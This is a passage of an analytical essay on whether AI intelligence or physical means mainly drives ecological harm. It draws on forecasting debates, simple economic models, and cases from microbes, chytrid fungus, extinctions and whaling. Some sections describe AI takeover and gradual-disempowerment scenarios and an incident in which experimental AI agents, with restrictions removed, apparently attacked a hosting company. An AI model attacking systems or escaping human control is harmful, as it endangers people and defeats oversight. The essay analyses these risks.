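Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters most here, because a system without machinery would get it by persuading people. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, disputes the reasoning in a reply called *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He sees no reason to think that humans are near the maximum possible forecasting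 ability, because nothing selected for it on the African savannah, where they evolved. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that biology never fixed human ability, because people improve with training and better tools, including AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be.

The same reply criticises their claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. It argues that the claim is true by construction, since any improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the person using it. For years, teams of a human and a computer were thought to beat the strongest chess computer alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer helped. If the fishing manager approves every route the adviser suggests, "the manager with AI" is in effect just the adviser, because the manager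 no longer limits anything.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* addresses Patel's point that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. It says that powerful people hire physicists because they can't raise their own intelligence. It concludes that power takes intelligence, courage and goals. It argues that computers don't need courage, that people will give them goals, and that they will be able to hire both people and other AI systems. But hiring takes money, and powerful people usually had money or held office before they hired physicists.

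People can also remove a limit deliberately. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an experiment by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames the experimenters. By his account, they took a common kind of software agent that millions of programmers use with few problems, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran the agents with poor containment. They did this because they badly wanted progress on a hacking test. Newport therefore attributes the attack to what the agents had access to. The agents' skill must have contributed too, since unskilled agents could have done little with the same access. Even on his account, though, the incident counts against relying on outside limits, because the organisation responsible for maintaining them removed them.

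Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this. They describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, and their claim about outside limits includes the words "and should be", which make it partly a call to maintain those limits. They planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026, for publication in 2027. So far their framework gives good reasons to think that people can keep control of the machinery, but not that they will, and companies have a strong financial reason to give up that control.

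### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, tells several versions of a story in which many companies and AI systems together destroy the conditions for human life, though no single one of them is the cause.

The story begins with an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing firms use it to sell "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The most automated firms start to trade mainly with each other. Some supply materials, land, buildings and power, and others have robots that can make almost anything from these supplies. Together they form a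 "production web" that can run without outside input. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

Each company in the web aims, loosely speaking, to maximise production. Goods become very cheap. The companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records that would have shown what was happening. Worried board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts are no help because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, who have never had so many cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The web gradually uses up or destroys things that humans need and machines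 don't. Critch's examples are arable land, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

Most animals also need soil, fresh water and oxygen, so losing them would be an ecological catastrophe as well as a human one. Industry already takes soil and fresh water, and an economy many times larger could take far more. The loss of oxygen is less plausible. The atmosphere holds roughly a million billion tonnes of it, and burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up less than one percent. Critch does not explain what would consume the rest. Without the loss of oxygen, the scenario would lead to regional collapses and perhaps a mass extinction, but probably not the end of complex life.

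Critch's main claim is that the details hardly matter, because competition drives every variant to the same end. In one variant, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand regular reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. He calls this kind of competition a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that the roles in a market, such as producer and consumer, predict the outcome better than the choices of particular firms. Fisheries often work the same way, since other companies catch the fish if one keeps its boats in port.

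One reader, who called the post one of the most important on the subject, still doubted that companies would always make the most efficient change, because large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. Another reader thought the story was a distraction because, in his view, most of the danger comes from agents with aims of their own.

A further difficulty is that the story reaches its fatal ending only if the firms' aims drift away from those of their owners, so it depends on goals as well as on machinery. An automated firm that did what its shareholders wanted could join the same web, trade just as fast and produce just as cheaply, and then spend its profits on whatever they wanted, including drinkable water and breathable air. But shareholders' interests protect ecosystems less than they protect people, because owners could insist on clean water and good food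 for themselves and still let the web clear a rainforest on another continent.

A production web would probably also need intelligence. The management software has to settle quarrels among staff, and the robots have to be able to build almost anything. In the fastest version, automated organisations learn to model human institutions very reliably and negotiate nuclear disarmament with heads of state. Together, these systems would be more capable than any a fishing company could buy today. In the slower versions, however, none of them has to plan a world takeover or even understand that one is happening. They need to be good at business, and people and competition bring about the takeover.

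### Losing control without a takeover

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a similar scenario, with dates, in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. "Omnicide" is their word for the killing of all or almost all humans, which nobody intends in this scenario. Language models handle most business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend the robots and argue about whether they are sentient, and some countries grant them legal rights. Politicians promise to approve whatever their AI advisers recommend. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost everything better than humans, who become a minority of customers and voters.

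In more and more regions, covering fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines earns more than farming them, so food runs short. In some places, pollution rises to levels that are toxic to people but harmless to robots. Humans protest, but they have no economic or political power left, and most of them starve within a few years.

The loss of farmland matters less for wildlife than for people. A wheat field supports few species, and if machines abandoned some of the fields without building on them, many plants and animals would return. The greater danger is that in an economy that no longer needs farmland, there would be no reason to build only on farmland. Solar panels work just as well on a meadow, and pollution toxic to people would presumably poison many other animals.

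The timetable is extremely fast, and Critch and Tsimerman present the scenario as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. The scenario also relies on very capable machines. Society hands over its work and its politics because the robots are better at both, and when some humans turn to violence, "intellectually and physically superior machines" kill them. Intelligence causes this outcome by making AI systems attractive to employ, but the systems don't need to outwit anyone to gain control, because employers and governments gladly give it to them.

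Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this kind of process gradual disempowerment. As Critch and Tsimerman summarise it, humanity might slowly lose control of large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. This could happen, for example, if governments and companies stopped needing people. At present they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives ordinary people some influence over what they do. If machines filled all of those roles, a government could ignore its citizens with little harm to itself.

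Other species have never had such influence. They can't strike, vote or withhold taxes, and those that have recovered, such as green sea turtles, did so because people acted for them. Gradual disempowerment would therefore harm ecosystems by weakening their human defenders. A conservation law might still exist with no voter or official able to enforce it. But people have used their influence to clear forests as well as to protect them, so losing it would not be purely bad for nature. The effect on ecosystems would depend on what the automated economy was built to produce and how much land it needed.

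Nobody has observed any of these stories from beginning to end, and none comes with a calculated probability. Their early steps are familiar, since firms already automate to keep up with competitors and countries already loosen rules to attract business. The last step, in which people see the damage and can't stop it, has the least support. People have banned profitable things before, and a production web would be vulnerable during the years when it still bought its power and spare parts from human companies.

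### Agency without intelligence

A stronger version of this view leaves out high intelligence altogether. A thing can have a simple, life-like kind of agency if it takes in energy and materials, maintains itself and reproduces without anyone directing each step. The argument is that these abilities are dangerous in themselves. An invasive weed, for example, has all of them without a mind.

In the fastest of Critch's stories, three automated organisations cover the Earth's surface with factories whose main product is more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, the number of factories would multiply by six every day, and within a fortnight a single factory would have more descendants than the Earth has hectares of land. Running a factory would require no understanding of anything beyond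 its own assembly line. The calculation illustrates how little thought the process requires. It does not estimate how fast the process could happen, because real factories would run short of ore, power and transport very early on.

Critch thinks such factories are more likely to appear where several organisations compete, because competition favours whichever builds fastest. Selection can then partly replace planning, because nobody has to work out that expansion is a good strategy if the organisations that expand are the ones that survive.

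But somebody would have to design the first factory, and engineers have never built a machine that can find its materials and copy itself completely. Designing one would take a great deal of intelligence, human or artificial, even if the finished machine had hardly any. A machine that follows fixed rules is also easier to fight than one that can plan, because it would not work out how to restore its electricity if people cut it off.

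Weapons can do great damage without copying themselves. In another of Critch's stories, two countries connect attack detectors to their arsenals and set the weapons to retaliate automatically with everything they have. One detector malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. The result is the same in a variant where people control the response but are instructed to retaliate whenever the detector reports an attack. The detector is less intelligent than the crude controller of the fishing fleet, but a single error is enough to start the war. Critch and Tsimerman describe a slower version in which leaders write their "red lines" directly into the software of drone fleets. One small violation sets off an automatic response, which crosses another line and sets off a further response.

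A crude system can do lasting damage if nobody is willing to stop it. In the factory story, people receive free solar-powered houses, and homeowners who might object get cars and yachts. The automated organisations choose these gifts to prevent opposition, so they are reasoning strategically even if the factories are not. Ordinary companies have much the same effect without intending to, by selling people things they want. A badly planned fishing fleet could keep operating for years because it sells cheap fish.

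## The view that the two factors cannot be ranked in general

A badly planned fishing fleet can stay in business by selling cheap fish. Its catch then depends on its ships, its controller and its customers, and there may be no answer to how much each contributes. On this view, either intelligence or physical means can be the main driver of harm in a particular case, but neither is in general.

### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

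The psychologist Donald Hebb made a similar point about heredity and upbringing in a 1958 textbook. Students at the time could read that heredity determined 80% of a person's intelligence and environment the other 20%. Hebb thought this was nonsense. In a passage quoted in *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles* (Tredoux, 2019), he compared it to asking how much the width of a field contributes to its area. The area is the width multiplied by the length, so neither contributes any area without the other.

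The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, explains when causes have separate shares in a result. If two men lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. Lewontin concludes that nobody can divide an individual result between its causes unless the causes work entirely independently.

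The philosopher Elliott Sober developed this argument in "Apportioning Causal Responsibility" (1988). When gravity and an electric force act on the same particle, a physicist can say how much each contributes, because each would have accelerated the particle by a definite amount on its own. But a plant's genes would not have produced any definite part of its height without soil, water or light.

When two fishing fleets work separate bays, one can count the fish that each takes. The catch of a fleet directed by a planner cannot be divided between the two in this way. Ships with nothing to steer them would stay in harbour, and a planner would catch nothing if nobody read its messages, but together they could empty a bay.

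### Which factor made the difference

It still makes sense to ask which factor accounts for the difference between two given cases. If two fields are both 2 metres wide, but one is 3 metres long and the other is 5 metres long, length accounts for the whole difference in area.

When both factors change, it is less clear how much each contributed. For example, widening a field from 2 to 4 metres and lengthening it from 3 to 5 increases its area from 6 to 20 square metres, a gain of 14. Widening alone would add 6, and lengthening alone would add 4. The other 4 square metres are a corner that exists only because both sides grew. Width therefore accounts for 6 of the 14 if we count the widening first, and 10 if we count the lengthening first.

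Tredoux, whose self-published essay sides with heredity, objects that two factors can be equally essential without being equally important. He points out that logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which does help with the two fields. The width doubled and the length grew by two thirds. These proportions are the same whichever change comes first, so one can say that width made more difference. But the method works only for factors that multiply, and people disagree about whether intelligence and physical means do.

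Tredoux also argues that, even in a single rectangle, the longer side contributes more to the area. That comparison requires measuring both sides in the same unit. Nobody has a unit for both planning skill and ships, so the comparison can't show that a system has "more" intelligence than equipment.

Researchers often avoid the problem by studying a whole group. Analysis of variance, a statistical method, divides the variation within a group into portions, one for each factor and one for their interaction. For the hundred equal-sized fleets imagined earlier, it would attribute none of the variation in catch to size. Lewontin objected that such results describe only the group studied. The portion attributed to genes depends on how much environments vary in that group, and vice versa.

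He also shows that removing one source of variation can increase the total variation. If everyone lived in the same environment, people might differ more than before, because genes might matter more in that environment. Similarly, if a government gave every fishing company as many ships as the largest one had, catches might vary more, because good planning would increase a company's catch more when it had more ships.

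The best factor to act on may not be the one that explains the variation, as with the fishing gear that spared the turtles. Lewontin gives the example of inherited disorders of metabolism. Some of these are treatable because a simple change in the environment may completely alter a trait, even if genes explain all the variation in it.

Lewontin would rather study what geneticists call a norm of reaction, a table that gives the result for every combination of genes and environment. One experiment measured the survival of fruit-fly larvae from many genetic strains at three temperatures. A few strains did badly at all three, but most strains changed rank with temperature, and the best at one was often not the best at another. The equivalent for AI would be a table of the ecological damage that a system could do at every combination of intelligence and access. Nobody has one, although several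 writers have suggested what it should include.

### Factors besides intelligence and equipment

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make effective power depend on six things:

- the system's cognitive abilities;
- its autonomy, meaning how much it does without human approval;
- the resources it can use;
- the authority that people have delegated to it;
- its coordination with other systems and organisations;
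- its surroundings, including institutions and controls.

Proponents of this view don't specify how these factors combine, and they refuse to multiply them into a single score because a zero for any factor would make the whole score zero. A text-only planner with no tools would score zero and look harmless, even though a minister might act on its advice. A zero for persistence would also be misleading, because a single action may do lasting damage even if the system never acts again.

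The list separates authority from technical access, which the word "access" can blur. Authority is what a system has permission to do, while its technical access may go further. A fishing company's AI adviser may have no authority to change a ship's course but still have the password to the navigation software. The list also usefully includes coordination, which need not be deliberate. Systems that share a model or data can all make the same mistake. If a hundred fleets relied on the same inflated estimate of the cod stock, they would all overfish without planning to.

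*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is a conceptual preprint that does not measure these factors. It considers human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and people's permanent loss of control, but not damage to ecosystems. It also does not claim that more of any factor always means more risk. For example, more resources can fund better monitoring.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrows from economics and proposes talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Planes are then the limiting factor, the input whose shortage keeps more of the others from helping much.

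Amodei suggests five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Three of them match Kelly's argument about experiments and Barak and Edelman's about forecasting: the speed of the outside world, missing data, and systems too complex or chaotic to predict. The other two are the laws of physics and the constraints that people impose through laws, habits and institutions.

The importance of these limits varies by field. Like Kelly, Amodei doubts that greater intelligence would help particle physicists much without a larger collider, but he expects it to help biologists a great deal. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei takes this as a sign that biologists lacked insight and not just laboratories.

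Amodei was writing about the good that AI could do, and one of his five limits, human constraints, works differently for harm. He says that an AI system with the right goals would not want to break laws or hurt people, so these constraints would slow it down. A system with bad goals would respect them only as far as people could enforce them. How much this limit matters therefore depends on the system's goals as well as its intelligence.

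### A model with numbers

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, whether they are complements (each of little use without the other) or substitutes (each able to replace the other). Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply it to AI and the economy. They say that physical equipment, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel, changes the world, and that intelligence makes these changes less wasteful. Once equipment is working at its physical limits, more intelligence adds nothing. In a car factory, for example, a smarter controller can reduce scrap, but it can't make the machines run faster than their top speed.

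The same formula can illustrate the dispute about ecosystems. Let I be a system's intelligence, M its physical means and H its capacity to do harm:

H = (0.5 × I^r + 0.5 × M^r)^(1/r)

The number r sets how easily one factor can replace the other. The factors are complements when r is below zero and substitutes when it is above zero. At r = 1, a unit of one can fully replace a unit of the other. The formula is undefined at r = 0, but H approaches the square root of I × M as r approaches zero. The model is only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

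Suppose that I and M both start at 1, so H equals 1 and the two factors are equally important. Intelligence then rises to 100 while physical means stay at 1. A further 1% rise in intelligence would now raise H by I^r / (I^r + M^r) of 1%, and a 1% rise in physical means would raise it by M^r / (I^r + M^r) of 1%. These two fractions add up to one, so each can serve as that factor's share of the effect of raising both.

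| r | Relationship | H | Share of intelligence | Share of physical means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | complements | about 2 | 1% | 99% |
| near 0 | in between | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | substitutes | about 30 | 91% | 9% |

If intelligence and physical means are complements, the hundredfold rise in intelligence has only about doubled the capacity for harm, H. Doubling intelligence again would raise H from 1.98 to 1.99, and more intelligence alone could never raise it above 2. Doubling physical means would raise it to 3.9. If the two are substitutes, doubling intelligence would raise H from 30 to 57, while doubling physical means would raise it only to about 33.

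Swapping the starting numbers, so that a fleet has a hundred times the equipment and no extra intelligence, also swaps the shares. The model therefore has no built-in bias toward either factor. The scarcer factor matters more if the two are complements, and the more plentiful one if they are substitutes.

These shares compare percentage changes. In the last row of the table, one more unit of physical means would add about 2.3 to H, while one more unit of intelligence would add only about 0.3, because one unit doubles physical means but raises intelligence by 1%. Anyone asking which factor would be more dangerous to increase slightly must first decide what counts as a slight increase in each.

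The formula also has a serious flaw. With r at 0.5 and no physical means, H would still be 25, although even Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a perfect planner with no output would change nothing. Intelligence can therefore reduce the physical means needed, but not to zero. The formula leaves out goals and barriers, and its smooth curve can't represent a fish stock that survives moderate fishing and then collapses.

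### When intelligence produces physical means

In the model so far, physical means are fixed. People on the intelligence side reject this assumption because they think a better planner will obtain more ships. Suppose M is proportional to I^k. If k is 0, more intelligence brings no more equipment. If k is 1, doubling intelligence doubles the equipment, and if k is 2, the equipment quadruples.

When r is near 0, a 1% rise in intelligence now raises H by about 0.5 + 0.5k percent. The 0.5 is the direct effect of better planning, and the 0.5k comes from the extra equipment. If k is 1, the total is twice what it would be with fixed equipment. The next table gives the totals for all three values of r, again starting from I = 100 and M = 1.

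| Percentage rise in H when I rises by 1% | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = −1 (complements) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| r near 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| r = 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

The top row changes most. If intelligence and equipment are complements, extra intelligence is nearly useless to a system that can't obtain equipment, but very useful to one that can. So someone can agree that ships are the limiting factor and still worry mainly about intelligence, because a more intelligent system might be able to obtain ships. If the factors are substitutes, the value of k hardly matters, since a good planner can do a lot of damage with the ships it has.

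Much of the disagreement between the two sides can be expressed in terms of k and r. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to obtain equipment easily, which means a high k, and to do a lot with very little, which means a high r. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside limits to keep k low. Kelly argues that no amount of thought replaces an experiment, which implies a low r.

Critch's production web is harder to classify. In his story, better software leads to more factories, which suggests a high k. But if the companies would have automated anyway to keep up with their rivals, M rises without any increase in I, and competition explains more of the rise than intelligence does.

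The value of k also depends on the time period considered. Amodei expects other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, and expects intelligent systems to find more ways around those limits over time, though never around the laws of physics. A system might acquire no ships in its first month but a large fleet within ten years. Someone who expects a sudden catastrophe and someone who expects decades of gradual expansion could therefore give different values of k for the same system without disagreeing about any fact.

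### Whether "it depends" is an empty answer

One might object that "it depends" does not answer the question. Sienicki and Sienicki list six factors but never say how they combine, so their list is compatible with every possible outcome. If a clever system with little equipment did great damage, one could cite its abilities, and if it did none, one could cite its lack of resources. The list is therefore of little help to a government deciding whether to restrict powerful models or automated fleets first.

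The objection is fair against a bare list of factors but weaker against a model that includes r and k. Kording and Marinescu say that their version turns "disagreements about outcomes into disagreements about measurable parameters". One could learn about r by giving planners of different ability the same simulated fleet and seeing whether their catches level off as ability rises. Giving them the same starting budget and counting each planner's ships after a simulated year would help with k. If catches levelled off early and better planners got no more ships, this would support the view that physical means are the main driver. If better planners quickly got much larger fleets, this would support the view that intelligence is the main driver, whether or not catches levelled off for a fleet of fixed size.

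Such tests would be difficult because intelligence has no agreed scale, and without one k has no definite value. Squaring every intelligence score, for example, would halve k without changing anything about the systems. Kording and Marinescu partly avoid this by measuring their AI input as effective computing power, the amount of hardware multiplied by how fully and how efficiently it is used. But this measures what goes into a system rather than its intelligence, and they allow that doubling the input may less than double the intelligence.

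Lewontin's problem also applies, because a result from one group of systems may not hold for far more capable ones. In the model with complements, the two factors have equal shares when both are at 1, but if intelligence alone rises to 100, its share falls to 1%. The rule is the same at both points, yet an experiment at the first would be very misleading about the second. The real r and k may also change as systems improve, for instance if a new kind of robot let a planner do work that used to need a shipyard.

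Kording and Marinescu take their value of r from estimates of how easily machines and workers replace each other in manufacturing, which shows how little anyone has measured so far. Under these estimates, physical equipment and intelligence are complements. The estimates are a reasonable starting point for a model of wages and output, but they are weaker evidence about harm, because a factory has to make something that works, while damaging an ecosystem often takes much less precision.

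The argument that interacting causes have no fixed shares rules out only a ranking that holds for every possible combination of intelligence and equipment. One factor could still be the scarce one in every case that is likely to arise. For example, if every air force had spare pilots and too few planes, a general would be right to say that planes were the problem.

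## What happens when one factor changes and the other stays fixed

In some real cases, either intelligence or physical means changed a great deal while the other hardly changed or was missing. Microbes have transformed the planet without any intelligence. Whalers have used far better ships than their great-grandfathers did, with the same kind of brain. Since 2024, researchers have given language models of different ability the same simulated fishing boats. None of these comparisons isolates a single factor, because something else always changed too.

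### Great damage without a mind

Cyanobacteria are single-celled organisms that live on sunlight, water and carbon dioxide and give off oxygen as waste. About 2.4 billion years ago, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation, oxygen began to build up in the air, which had held less than a hundred-thousandth of today's amount. Many microbes had evolved without oxygen and could not tolerate it, so it probably killed a lot of them and confined others to places it didn't reach, such as deep mud. The oxygen may also have helped bring on a severe ice age by destroying much of the methane that kept the planet warm.

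Intelligence is therefore not necessary for change on a planetary scale. Cyanobacteria only had to reproduce, using materials available across much of the sea, though geology also helped. They may have produced oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before it accumulated, because volcanic gases and minerals absorbed it, and it may have built up only once that absorption weakened. Microbes leave few fossils, so nobody can count the species that died out. Calling the event simply damage is also odd, because animals later evolved to depend on oxygen. Its main weakness as a precedent for AI is that it happened slowly, and people would have a very long time to respond to anything so slow.

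The fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* has worked much faster. It infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians and causes chytridiomycosis, an often fatal disease. In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) estimated that the disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5% of all described amphibian species. Ninety of these are extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 have lost more than 90% of their numbers. All but one of the declines involve this fungus, and the other involves a related species. For comparison, cats threaten about 430 species and rodents about 420.

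The figure of 501 is disputed. Scheele and colleagues attributed a decline to the fungus if someone had found infected animals dying in the wild or, failing that, if the decline fitted what is known about how the disease behaves. Most of this evidence is retrospective, because the declines peaked in the 1980s and scientists only discovered the fungus in 1998. Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020), in a comment on the paper, called its data and methods deficient and said that nobody yet knew which or how many species the disease had affected. Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020) replied that this assessment was narrow and stood by the figure of at least 501.

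Poor records make the dispute hard to settle. Few people monitored amphibians over long periods before 1980, according to *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines* (2025), and at first scientists argued about whether some declines were natural fluctuations. Scientists are still re-examining old cases. In *Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic*, Boyette, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) link the arrival of the fungus to earlier unexplained declines in Brazil's Atlantic Forest.

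That challenge concerns the count, but there is good evidence that the fungus can wipe out the frogs at a site by itself. In *Witnessing extinction in real time*, a biologist recalls returning to a protected site in Central America in December 1996. The weather was perfect for frogs, but many of those she caught died in her hands, and they later turned out to have the fungus. The forest was intact, so habitat loss can't explain these deaths.

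Ordinary bacterial compounds kill individual cells of the fungus, and keepers can clear it from captive frogs fairly quickly. But in the late stages of the disease, each infected frog probably releases hundreds of millions of spores, according to *Riders of a Modern-Day Ark*, and nobody can treat every frog in a rainforest. The fungus is dangerous because it reproduces itself, which is also what made cyanobacteria important. Each frog it infects becomes a new source of infection, whereas trawlers can't make more trawlers. Recovery is also slow. Scheele and colleagues found early signs of it in only 60 of the 292 surviving species with known trends.

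People are the main confounder here. The fungus probably came from Asia, and Scheele and colleagues think that human trade helped it to spread. So it probably travelled on ships and aircraft, which took a lot of intelligence to build, although no one was trying to spread it. For some species, habitat loss, climate and other invasive species also worsened the decline.

These cases show that mindless things can do enormous damage if they reproduce and find suitable surroundings. We can infer little from them about a badly planned fishing fleet, which stays the same size until someone builds more ships.

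### The same brain with growing means

Modern humans have existed for around 300,000 years, with brains about as large as ours for most or all of that time. If they damaged ecosystems much more in some periods than in others, the difference must come mostly from their tools, numbers, knowledge or aims, or from the places they reached.

The first large wave of losses came when humans had only very simple tools. About 50,000 years ago, there were more than 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of land animals weighing over 44 kilograms. *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents*, a 2004 review by Barnosky, Koch and colleagues, reports that at least 97 of them had died out by 10,000 years ago. They included mammoths, giant ground sloths and the diprotodon, a wombat relative as heavy as a rhinoceros. Australia and the Americas lost most of their large mammals,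 while Africa, where animals had long lived alongside humans, lost far fewer.

Hunting could have done this even if hunters killed only a small share of the animals each year, because large mammals breed slowly. If a population can grow by at most 5% a year and hunters take 6%, it shrinks by about 1% a year. At that rate, a million animals would fall to about forty in a thousand years, although no generation of hunters would notice much difference.

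Researchers have argued for decades over whether hunting or climate drove many large ice age animals extinct. Temperatures and vegetation changed quickly at the end of the last ice age, and some extinctions in North America coincide with both this change and the spread of human hunters. Grayson and Meltzer argued in *A requiem for North American overkill* (2003) that there was good evidence of hunting for only a couple of the genera that died out there. But many of the same animals had survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods. Mammoths also survived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic until about 4,000 years ago, long after they had disappeared from the mainland. Sandom and colleagues compared regions worldwide in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014) and found that losses matched the history of human settlement much better than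 changes in climate.

New Zealand is the clearest case because people settled there only around 1300, when the climate was changing little. Moa, flightless birds the largest of which weighed over 200 kilograms, were extinct within roughly two centuries. The case that hunting caused the extinctions is therefore strong on islands and good on several continents, but climate probably contributed in some places.

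These extinctions don't clearly show how much intelligence matters, because the hunters' brains and weapons arrived together and their effects can't be separated. Hunters with spears, fire and cooperation wiped out species that far stronger predators had not, which suggests that intelligence matters more than equipment. But people with much the same brains had lived in Africa for a very long time without wiping out its elephants. The animals that the newcomers met in America and New Zealand had never learned or evolved to avoid humans.

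Whaling allows a better comparison because there are catch records and nobody thinks that whalers became more intelligent. Until the second half of the nineteenth century, most whalers rowed up to whales in open boats and threw harpoons by hand. They could kill sperm and right whales, which are fairly slow and usually float when dead. They rarely caught blue and fin whales, which swim fast and tend to sink when killed.

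In the 1860s a Norwegian whaler, Svend Foyn, combined a steam-powered catcher boat with a cannon that fired an exploding harpoon. Crews held dead whales with winches and strong lines and pumped air into them to keep them afloat. Factory ships with a ramp in the stern followed in the 1920s. Their crews could haul up and process whole whales at sea, so they no longer needed a station on land or a government's permission to use one.

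Sperm whales are a good test because they were hunted with both sailing ships and modern equipment. Whalers in sailing ships killed about 300,000 between the early 1700s and the end of the 1800s. Whalers with modern equipment killed roughly the same number from 1900 to 1962, and again from 1962 to 1972. The annual average rose from about 1,600 in the sailing era to about 30,000 in that last decade. In *Emptying the Oceans*, Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014) estimate that whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales of all species in the twentieth century.

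Blue whales suffered the sharpest decline. Whalers killed more than 29,000 of them in the 1930–31 Antarctic season alone. Branch, Matsuoka and Miyashita estimated in 2004 that the Antarctic blue whale population fell from about 239,000 before industrial hunting to about 360 in the early 1970s. Hunters in rowing boats could not have killed this many whales, however intelligent they were.

Whaling's markets, finances and regulation changed along with its ships and harpoons. In the early twentieth century, manufacturers learned to harden whale oil into margarine, which gave it a huge new market decades after kerosene had begun to replace it in lamps. Companies also had more capital. Governments agreed quotas after the Second World War, but for years they counted different species in a common unit, so a company could fill its quota with whichever species it met. Soviet fleets also falsified their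 reports, leaving out roughly 180,000 whales.

Most countries stopped commercial whaling under an international moratorium that took effect in the 1980s, and the world's annual catch is now a small fraction of what it was in the 1960s. Ships, engines and sonar kept improving, so people had the means to kill more whales than ever. They killed far fewer because their laws and aims had changed, and because whaling was less profitable with fewer whales left.

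### Whether tools count as intelligence

Yudkowsky's reply about guns applies to harpoons too. Somebody had to invent the exploding harpoon, and it took Foyn years of trials. On this view, the whalers of 1930 had more intelligence behind them than those of 1830, as well as better equipment, because they benefited from another century of thinking, much of it by chemists and engineers who never went to sea.

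Intelligence explains how the harpoon cannon came to exist, but not why a gunner in 1930 killed more whales than an equally clever harpooner a century earlier. The gunner had to know how to aim the cannon, but not how to design one. A tool lets people benefit from the intelligence of those who invented it. An AI system in charge of a modern fishing fleet would have the same advantage, and could do a great deal of harm without being able to invent anything.

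A more serious objection is that history cannot show what a large increase in intelligence would do, because human brains have never varied that much. Lewontin's warning that such results describe only the group studied applies here too. The nearest comparison across a wide gap in intelligence is between humans and other apes, which is subject to Carlsmith's doubts about the chimpanzee argument. Whaling supports the view that physical means explain differences between groups of people, but it is poor evidence about a machine that thinks far better than any person.

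### Better information for the same boats

Modern tuna fishing is closer to a case where a fleet's information changes but its ships and nets stay the same. Tuna gather under floating objects, so fishing companies set tens of thousands of rafts adrift every year to attract them. Most rafts now carry a buoy that reports its position by satellite, and many also have an echo-sounder, which uses sound to estimate the weight of fish below. The captain of a purse seiner, a ship that surrounds a whole school with a net, can read these estimates and sail to the raft that seems to have the most fish.

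Without the buoys, a captain would search for days and sometimes find a raft with few fish under it. In *Quantifying the increase in fishing efficiency due to the use of drifting FADs equipped with echosounders* (2021), a study of the French fleet, Wain, Guéry and colleagues estimated that echo-sounders raised a ship's catch by roughly a tenth each time it set its net on one of its own rafts. The effect over a whole season could be larger, since captains also waste less time and fuel on poor rafts.

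Catching more tuna per trip doesn't necessarily harm the ecosystem, since a company could use the same information to catch its quota in fewer trips. But nets set around rafts also catch sharks, other species, and many young bigeye and yellowfin tuna that haven't yet bred. Lost rafts also drift onto coral reefs. If captains earn more by catching more, better information will probably add to this harm unless the rules limit the total catch or the number of rafts. Regional fishing authorities limit how many active buoys each ship may follow.

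The buoys and rafts are physical equipment, so they don't isolate the effect of intelligence perfectly. But an echo-sounder affects the tuna only by improving decisions about where to send existing ships. Software that interprets the echoes more accurately would have the same kind of effect without adding equipment at sea, and companies already use machine learning for this.

### Different intelligence with the same tools

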